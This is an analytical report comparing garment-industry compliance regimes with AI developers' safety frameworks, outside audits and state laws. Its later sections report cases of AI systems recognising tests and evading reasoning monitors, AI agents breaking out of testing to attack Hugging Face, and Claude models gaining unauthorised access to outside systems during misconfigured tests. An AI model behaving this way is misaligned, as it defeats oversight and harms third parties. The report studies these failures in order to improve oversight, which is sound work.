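Factory owners originally had no say in running the Accord. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* recounts how some of them attacked the programme in 2018 with the government's support. When the government threatened to shut it down, brands and unions agreed to hand its daily work in Bangladesh to a new council, which took over in June 2020. Owners share control of the council with brands and unions, and campaigners object because the inspectors now answer partly to the owners whose factories they inspect.

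The handover could have been a useful test because it changed who was in charge but kept the main safety requirements. However, the pandemic hit the industry that same year, and the council later changed its method, which makes progress hard to track.

Factory owners have accepted safety inspections by engineers more readily than outside scrutiny of pay and unions. Workers have filed over 4,000 complaints through the programme about health and safety, which it defines broadly enough to include maternity benefits and forced overtime. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that the programme would start taking complaints about wages, contracts and basic labour rights. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, pending a slower rollout starting with selected factories. The Financial Express' *RSC to expand activities beyond safety issues amid industry disagreement* reports that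 industry representatives wanted the council to finish its safety work first.

In September 2026 the International Accord had 300 member brands, its highest number yet. They bought from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employed 3.4 million workers. The parties re-signed the Pakistan agreement in February 2026. The framework's first term ends on 31 December 2026, and it renews automatically until the end of 2029 unless one side gave notice by early October. The Bangladesh agreement needed separate talks, which brands and unions were preparing for in April.

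### What happens when violations become public

Better Work, the ILO's inspection programme, was already inspecting factories when it began publishing results, so the effect of publication can be tested separately from the Accord's other features. It opened an online portal for Jordan and Vietnam in 2016, Indonesia and Haiti in 2017, and Nicaragua in 2018. Anyone can look up a factory on the portal and see which of the selected standards it has broken and how it responded.

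Li and colleagues compared 1,841 factories in these five countries and in two that were not on the portal, Bangladesh and Cambodia. Better Work's assessors answer about 200 yes-or-no questions on each visit. The researchers kept the 153 questions that stayed the same throughout and sorted them by whether the portal published the answer. They then used two statistical methods to estimate how much more compliance rose in the five countries than in the other two.

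| Type of standard | Number of standards | Gain, first method (percentage points) | Gain, second method (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Unpublished, on the same subjects | 57 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Unpublished, on other subjects | 72 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant. By the smaller estimates, publication led a typical factory to meet about four more of the 153 standards. Because the factories already met about nine in ten, this modest gain may have closed roughly a quarter of the gap to full compliance.

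On average, factories did not neglect the unpublished standards to look good on the published ones. Li and colleagues suggest that public attention makes some managers take compliance more seriously in general, for example by giving their compliance staff more authority.

The portal opened for whole countries at once, so the study effectively compares five countries with two, despite its thousands of assessments. Compliance could have risen on all kinds of standards because the five became better at enforcing labour law after 2016, rather than because of the portal. Compliance in the two groups moved in parallel before the portal opened, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The margins of error are also calculated as if each factory were separate evidence, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Cambodia is an imperfect comparison because it has published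 violations on a different website since 2014. Reclassifying Cambodia and Haiti as countries with publication throughout made the estimated gains larger.

### Who reads the portal?

The study found no sign that publicity works through brands' fear for their reputations in rich countries, as campaigners usually expect. Factories supplying more transparent brands did not improve more once their violations were public. The test was crude, because the researchers had buyers' names for only one year and gave the lowest transparency score to the 58% of assessments where the buyer was unrated or unknown. But the portal doesn't name the brands, so shoppers can't easily connect a violation with a shop.

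Local scrutiny had a mixed effect. Li and colleagues counted earlier news reports of labour, environmental and other problems at each factory. With each additional report, the gain after publication was 0.35 points larger on published standards but 0.42 points smaller on unpublished standards about other subjects. There are three times as many of these unpublished standards, so the heavily reported factories seem to have improved less overall. The average result had appeared to rule out such neglect of unpublished standards. Badly run factories may attract reporters and have only enough staff to fix what the public can see.

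Better-managed factories gained more on all three types of standard. The researchers scored management on 13 practices, such as checking regularly for risks and making someone responsible for a policy. On published standards, a factory with 12 practices gained about 1.7 points more than a factory with 2. This fits Boudreau's finding that outside pressure had a larger effect in better-managed factories. However, the pattern is not robust, because it reversed when the researchers reclassified Cambodia and Haiti.

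Factories with a union did not gain measurably more than those without one. Li and colleagues don't conclude that unions are unimportant. Some of the unions could not operate freely, and unions in Cambodia and Indonesia have asked for a bigger role in the disclosure programme. Under the Accord, by contrast, a union that reads about a missed deadline can act on it.

### Labour law, newspapers and the buyer's home country

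A factory's surroundings may matter even when nobody publishes its audits. In *Codes in Context*, Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2014) analysed 44,383 audits that one company conducted at 21,836 workplaces in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009. They counted violations on subjects that codes treat the same way everywhere, such as child labour, hours, safety and minimum wages, and left out union rights. The average audit found 6.4 violations.

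The table shows how the number of violations differed where each feature was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| Feature | Difference in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | 1.71 fewer |
| Public-minded attitudes in the buyer's country | 0.99 fewer |
| Stronger legal protection of collective labour rights | 0.41 fewer |
| More ILO treaties ratified | 0.28 fewer (borderline significant) |
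| Higher income in the buyer's country | 0.17 fewer |

The number of international campaign groups per person in the factory's country made no detectable difference. Toffel and colleagues suspect that press freedom matters because local journalists can expose a factory and activists can get their findings reported. That would fit the Better Work result, in which public naming seems to have made factories improve. Factories also had fewer code violations where the law was already stronger, which is evidence against the idea that private codes simply replace governments.

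These are correlations, and the one for the buyer's country is especially doubtful. Nearly all the audits were for buyers in the United States, Germany and Canada. Germany had the least public-minded attitudes of all the buyer countries and Canada scored far above the United States, so the result may reflect other differences between German and Canadian buyers. Most of the survey questions used to measure these attitudes were about the environment. The correlation with press freedom has a similar problem, because many of the audits were in China, which differs from countries with a freer press in many other ways.

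A country's institutions also explain only a small part of the variation in violations. About 92% of it was between audits within the same country, where the law and the press are the same. A buyer that moved its orders from a country with weak institutions to one with strong ones could still easily end up with a factory that has many violations.

### What a due diligence law adds

A due diligence law requires companies to look for harm to people in their supply chains, try to prevent it and help put it right. Unlike a supplier code, it places the duty on the buyer. A brand can rewrite or ignore its own code, but not a statute. France, Germany and Norway have such national laws, and the European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024.

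The 2024 directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million, and foreign companies with enough sales in the EU. Its possible remedies included changes to a company's own purchasing practices, which most supplier codes leave out. National regulators would be able to investigate companies and fine them, with the maximum fine set at no less than 5% of turnover. People harmed by a company's failure to do its duty would be able to sue for damages, and unions could sue on their behalf.

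The EU weakened the directive before it applied to anyone. In 2025 it postponed the start by a year, and in early 2026 it adopted much larger changes. The directive now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover. The changes also removed the EU-wide rule on liability, so whether an injured worker can sue depends on each country's law. Governments have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029, so as of late 2026 there is no evidence of how well it works.

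The directive lets companies deal with the most serious and likely harms first. Critics told Li and colleagues that other problems might then be neglected. The Better Work results are mildly reassuring, since compliance improved on unpublished standards as well as published ones. But Better Work kept inspecting for all the standards, including those it didn't publish, whereas a buyer that decides to work on fire safety may send nobody to check wages.

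The more serious objection is that such laws produce paperwork. Lotfi and Walker (2026), in *Beyond Paper Compliance*, interviewed 22 people, including executives, campaigners, policymakers and lawyers, about forced labour in supply chains. They describe weak penalties, patchy enforcement and company statements full of stock phrases. Firms can leave subjects where they expect trouble out of their audits. When an audit uncovers forced labour, companies often drop the supplier, which leaves the victims without a job or compensation. A law that accepts a policy, an audit and a published statement as proof of diligence may give companies a legal reason to continue practices that had already failed.

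Interviews with 22 people can't show how often this happens, and some of the criticism concerns British and Australian laws that mainly require companies to publish a statement. Li and colleagues also report some agreement among researchers that early disclosure laws had symbolic effects. A law that lets someone sue should do better, but judges can also end up requiring documents. In the first full ruling under France's 2017 law, in December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal group La Poste to map its risks properly and set up a procedure for assessing its subcontractors, but declined to order the specific protective measures a union had requested. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

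Defenders of these laws can reply that paperwork is a necessary first step. Without a written risk map, a union can't show that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. Lotfi and Walker want stronger laws. They recommend legal liability, enough money for enforcement, compensation for victims, and prices that cover the cost of decent wages. The Accord's record partly supports the defenders' reply. It also depends on a lot of paperwork, but its inspection reports and deadlines gave the unions evidence to take to The Hague. The EU's changes, by contrast, kept most of the paperwork for the largest companies but made it less certain that a worker could use it in court.

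Public enforcement can also interfere with agreements that workers have negotiated. Lotfi and Walker warn that badly designed measures, such as import bans imposed without consulting workers, could undermine India's Dindigul Agreement, a set of binding contracts between a women-led union and major clothing companies. A ban stops a factory's goods at the border even if the union is already getting the problem fixed, and the union's members are the first to lose work.

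## Does the comparison with AI developers' safety commitments hold?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published document saying how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These risks are usually catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

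Like a supplier code, an AI developer's safety framework is a written promise about work that outsiders can't easily see. But the comparison is only an analogy, and there are others. For example, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### A checkable promise and a disputed one

By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they were following their own frameworks. This commitment is fairly precise about whether a company must hire a reviewer, but less precise about how good the review must be. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company then announces that a review took place. A developer could keep its promise this way and learn very little,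 much as Indian factories set up the workers' committees that codes called for without improving communication with workers.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much less clear. It requires special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this triggered the clause and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

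Either reading would be easy to apply if everyone agreed on it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, and published its clarification in the safety report for the model in dispute. By contrast, a factory that breaks a limit on working hours can't then decide that the limit applies only to certain orders.

Unclear wording explained few of the violations that persisted in factories. It may matter more for OpenAI's clause, because nobody outside the company can show that OpenAI broke it until someone settles what it means. Gap's pass mark and the Accord's repair deadlines were useful because they let people who hadn't written the standards see when to act on them.

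### The two arrangements compared

| | Supplier code | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The buyer | The developer |
| Who must carry it out? | The supplier, a separate company | The developer's own staff |
| Who checks? | The buyer's staff or a hired firm | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who pays an outside checker? | The buyer or the factory | The developer, under the audit law that Illinois has passed |
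| Who can punish a breach? | The buyer, by withdrawing orders | A state attorney general, by suing |
| What pulls the other way? | Low prices, tight deadlines and late changes | Competition to release better models first |

Because a developer writes its own rules, some of the factory findings apply less. No developer has to reconcile 30 customers' versions of a framework, and staff who don't understand a clause can ask the colleagues who drafted it. But a developer can choose promises it expects to be easy to keep, and revise the ones that turn out to be hard. A framework is therefore more like a buyer's promises about its own conduct than its demands on factories, though most supplier codes commit the buyer to nothing. The research on decoupling applies more strongly, because the company that benefits from looking responsible also decides what counts as keeping its promises.

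Nobody outside an AI developer has the kind of power over it that Gap had over its suppliers. Gap could threaten a factory because it would lose little by ordering elsewhere. A developer's managers can discipline a team that skips a safety test, but if they delay the model, their own company loses sales. The Gap study suggests that an outside penalty would help, though it can't show that a developer would respond as a clothing factory did.

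There are also far fewer AI developers than factories, and they are rich. The Gap study covered 1,366 factories, whereas California and Illinois apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An auditor could spend months at each developer and avoid the problems of a rushed two-day visit. Lack of money is also a weaker excuse for a company of this size than for a factory with a 2% profit margin.

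The factory findings on punishment are more relevant to AI because there are so few developers. An auditor in Pakistan said that brands don't punish large factories they rely on, and customers or governments could come to rely on a few AI developers in the same way. The small number of developers also makes the effect of any penalty hard to measure. Even the Gap study had too few audits to determine what happened in one of its periods, and a study of a dozen companies would be a much weaker test.

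### When nobody yet knows how to comply

A factory manager knows how to unlock a fire exit, but AI developers don't yet have an equally reliable way to establish that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Factory audits go wrong when managers stage compliance for the auditor. An AI test can go wrong in a similar way even if everyone at the company is honest, because the model itself may behave differently during the test.

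The evidence on penalties and training applies less to AI developers because some AI safeguards have not been invented. A penalty can't make a company use a method that doesn't exist, and nobody can teach it either. Nike's lean programme worked partly because a consultant from Toyota could teach a system that already existed.

But a developer can usually comply by waiting. If its framework requires a test that doesn't work yet, it can hold the model back until the test works, just as a factory can refuse overtime and deliver late. Both lose money from the delay. So a developer that says it could not test a model properly may still have chosen to release it, and a penalty can influence that choice.

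The kind of harm differs too. A factory's excessive overtime recurs every busy season, and an auditor with accurate records can count it. A framework is meant to prevent disasters that may never have happened before, so several years without one could mean the framework worked or the developer was lucky. Before-and-after studies like those of Nike and Fair Wear suppliers therefore help little in judging frameworks.

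Factory fires are a closer parallel, because a locked exit hurts nobody until there is a fire. The Ali Enterprises factory was newly certified when it burned. Because disasters are rare, the Accord counted hazards instead of collapses, and AI developers could count near misses. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But these counts have the same weakness as Nike's grades, because a developer that looks harder will find more incidents and may appear more dangerous than one that isn't looking.

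### Rivals instead of buyers

Much of the commercial pressure on a factory comes from the buyer that wrote the code, and the buyer could relieve it by paying ten cents more for a shirt or moving a delivery date. An AI developer faces pressure from rivals that its safety framework doesn't bind, so no single company could relieve it. The findings on purchasing practices still apply broadly, because companies tend to set a rule aside when following it costs money at the worst moment, but the remedy is different.

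Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released, citing the frameworks of Meta and OpenAI. A reasonable argument for this is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, holding back a second model that has it may protect very few people. But it would be strange for a supplier code to base a factory's limit on working hours on what the factory next door does, since one careless company could then lower the standard for all of them.

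The Accord is therefore a better model for AI safety commitments than a single company's code, because it bound many brands to the same rules at once. Homewood and colleagues hope that outside reviews could serve part of the same purpose. A published result would show each company whether its competitors were taking precautions, and if they were, the company might feel less pressure to release untested models.

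Employees may be a better source of information at an AI developer than at a factory. Garment workers who talk to auditors risk losing a job they badly need, while an AI engineer can probably find another one. The state laws also protect some whistleblowers. In Illinois, large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to whoever made the report, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The finding that frightened workers keep quiet therefore applies somewhat less to AI developers, although Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a risk for any review.

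### What would an outside reviewer see?

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass a compliance review with a framework that omits an important danger. The auditors at Rana Plaza were in a similar position, because the code they were checking against didn't cover the building's structure.

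Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test every new model for hacking ability before release. The reviewer could look at four kinds of evidence:

- An organisation chart shows that a testing team exists.
- An internal report shows that the team wrote up a test of this model.
- An interview with a tester may show that managers had already fixed the release date.
- The computer logs show when the test ran and on which version of the model.

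A reviewer who sees only the chart is like an auditor who confirms only that a factory has a harassment policy. Homewood and colleagues include all four kinds of evidence in their "comprehensive" option, which also translates the framework into a list of specific controls for the reviewer to check. This adds precision after the framework is written, and someone would have to decide what a clause like OpenAI's means before the next dispute.

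The consequences of a bad review also vary. Under the lightest option, the company doesn't have to delay anything, which resembles Gap's policy before mid-2016. The comprehensive option requires the company to delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. The proposal lets the company choose which option to adopt.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system called frontier AI auditing. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would get access to training processes, governance records and staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible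 yet. AI auditors today therefore can't rule out the equivalent of double bookkeeping, which most factory auditors can't rule out either.

Giving reviewers access is harder at AI companies than in factories. A stolen payroll file harms the workers named in it, but Homewood and colleagues think stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could threaten national security. They cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access banking data held by Capital One. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and keeping sensitive papers in a secure room. These precautions are sensible, but they also give AI companies more respectable reasons to refuse access than factory managers have.

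Both proposals also have to address how often reviews should happen. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even in their comprehensive option. Annual visits missed a lot in factories, even though the sewing machines stay the same all year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as an AI company changes its systems. They recommend extra reviews after major releases or incidents, along with automated monitoring.

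### Who chooses the AI auditor?

Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations when factories paid them, so the rules for paying AI auditors deserve attention. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want to explore new ways of paying auditors urgently, but haven't settled on a replacement. People who work at METR, an evaluation group, helped write both proposals, and Homewood and colleagues name METR as a possible reviewer, so these contributors may not be entirely neutral about whether more reviews are needed.

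Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

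These terms are better than those of many social audits, which often stay private. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, but they might affect whether it is hired again the next year. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditing organisations, though developers would still hire them. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Auditors would then have something to lose by being too lenient, which most factory auditors have not had.

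### The price of breaking your own framework

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has legally required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Unlike the unions in the Accord, who can bring cases themselves, an outside group such as the Midas Project can complain but can't sue for these penalties.

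SB 53 treats a developer as large starting at $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum penalty of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue for the year. A factory that failed Gap's audit twice risked losing one of its biggest customers. California could allege several violations at once, and a lawsuit also takes up a company's time and hurts its reputation. But judged by expected cost, the SB 53 penalty looks much closer to the weak incentives that factories ignored. Illinois will have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

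*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against copying a 700-item checklist into law.

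Verification is less developed. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, but lawmakers dropped the audits to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law firm Akerman wrote in 2026 that neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, yet had a clear mechanism for verifying compliance.

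Penalising broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to "adequate" testing is harder to sue than one that commits to ten named tests. Factories couldn't protect themselves this way because the buyer wrote the code. California limits the problem by listing subjects that a framework must cover, but *Trust but Verify* says the state must decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law.

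The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. As adopted in 2024, it sets a maximum for developers of general-purpose models of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026. A developer that broke its own safety framework could be fined only if it also breached the Act's duties. Safety frameworks also play a key role in the code of practice that accompanies the Act, according to Homewood and colleagues.

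### The first big test in California

As of early December 2026, California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 for breaking a framework, though it has sued a developer. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had earlier written a broader bill that the governor vetoed.

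An exact definition can leave out a serious event. Under the Illinois law, which borrows heavily from California's, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. An attack that hurts nobody could still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, but otherwise the company might not have to report it. The definition is precise enough that two readers could agree it excludes a two-day cyberattack.

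California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older and much vaguer laws. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

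The court hasn't ruled on these claims. If the state wins, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. Bonta could get such an order under a standard as loose as "public nuisance" because a court can decide what the words require and make a company obey.

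## Do AI developers have the capacity to keep their safety commitments?

A court can order an AI developer to test its models properly, but it can't supply a test that works. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for the ability to sabotage the company's safety research, and to hold back any model that could do it. To keep the promise, the company needs a test that would detect the ability, safeguards that would contain a model that has it, and security good enough to prevent the model's theft. It also needs trained staff, enough time before release for them to do the work, and somebody with the authority to delay the release if the results are bad.

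Most of the 2026 evidence on whether AI developers have the capacity to keep their safety commitments concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and has let METR, an evaluation group, review several of them.

### Would the tests detect a dangerous model?

A promise to test models is useful only if dangerous models are likely to fail the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and safe models always pass. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If it catches only one in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Either test would satisfy a promise to "test every model before release".

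METR has doubts of this kind about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

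A workshop with a locked fire exit may avoid a fire that kills hundreds only because it has five employees. If it hires 500 more, its good record won't show whether they could get out. AI models' capabilities are growing in a similar way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year.

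The October review was fairly light. METR's reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had better evidence that it left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it asked for no redactions. Still, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

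In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR didn't accept Anthropic's argument, but it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. This is reassuring about the models METR reviewed, but less so about Anthropic's methods, because the company could one day rely on equally weak evidence to reach a wrong conclusion.

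Testing gets harder still when a model can recognise a test. In March, METR (2026) said this problem was its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, because it might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model recognised that it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This could be because the model behaves better, or because it recognises the simulation more often, much as a factory can look better when the buyer has announced the audit.

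One way around this problem is to examine what happens inside the model instead of how it behaves. Anthropic's interpretability researchers build tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on them. But in the team's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

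Some tests stop working because models become too capable for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary written for security specialists, notes that models now score so high on the company's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can't tell a capable model from a more capable one. A developer in this position can still assume that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

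### Safeguards that weren't working

A framework that relies on safeguards works only if they are switched on. The same summary of the August report describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. After disclosing it, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

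A second failure occurred in cybersecurity tests that should have run offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The same outside partner built all four tests.

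Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

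Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in how the models behaved. Unclear wording had little to do with the incidents, since nobody thought these tests were supposed to reach the internet. A more exact rule might have helped by making someone check the connection before every run, but such a rule works only if someone has the job of checking and the partner's system lets them do it.

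The episode weakens Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critique by a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, points out that the company noticed the open connections only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also lists other lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

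On the other hand, no factory auditor could search 481 million records, but Anthropic had the means to look almost everywhere once it knew what to look for. It also found the fourth incident because an outsider was about to see the files. This fits the research Homewood and colleagues cite showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit.

### Security, staff and time

Keeping safety commitments also requires security, because a thief who copies a model isn't bound by the developer's framework. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, through weaknesses in other companies' software. That fell far short of stealing a model, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that training the next generation of models would require a higher standard of security and alignment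 than the company then had.

Anthropic has been moving people to meet that standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees who had been making models more capable now work on projects such as alignment. Few clothing factories could do anything similar. The move also suggests that the safety teams had been too small for the work. Experts in training large models may also need time to become good at detecting deception in them.

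Outside reviewers are scarcer. According to Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company hardware, and nearly the same access to internal tools that its own risk assessment team has. This is far better than the access a factory auditor gets in two days, but six people can't check everything at a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts.

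Reviews also take time that the schedule may not allow. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research almost four months later, on 5 November. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles in roughly that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Waiting four months for outside confirmation makes an early warning less useful.

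Anthropic has since introduced its own pause. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but the company took about seven months to find the incident from January.

### Waiting for capacity

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining will start in January instead of November, or later if necessary. The company wants the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

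The company's delay came unusually early, before it trained the model rather than before it sold it. A developer that waits until release has already spent the money on training, and its staff may already be using the model internally.

Assessments of the delay's effect differ. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These views are compatible, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly slowing the field, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training.

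The forecast is a good reason not to expect the delay to give governments or rival companies more time to prepare. It matters less for whether Anthropic will be ready in January, which depends on what its staff achieve in those six weeks. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei refers to "a higher standard" but doesn't say which test the model must pass or which attack the company's security must withstand, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would extend the delay if the work weren't finished by January.

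Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real. One asked in the comments whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people makes it less likely that the delay is only for show, but the public evidence isn't enough to be sure.

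The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders can put off a training run when they want to, but not that anything would force them to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not when Mowshowitz wrote about it. A tester at Anthropic who wants to stop a release therefore depends heavily on the chief executive agreeing.

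### Google, Meta and xAI

In a pilot assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let an outside organization, METR, examine the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, none of the four withheld information that was important to its conclusions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not take part.

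According to Mowshowitz, Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The remark is second-hand and may not describe how the company works. The idea has some merit, since engineers who treat safety as someone else's problem can do a lot of damage. But someone still has to run the safety tests and sign the results, and it is unclear who would do that if everyone is responsible.

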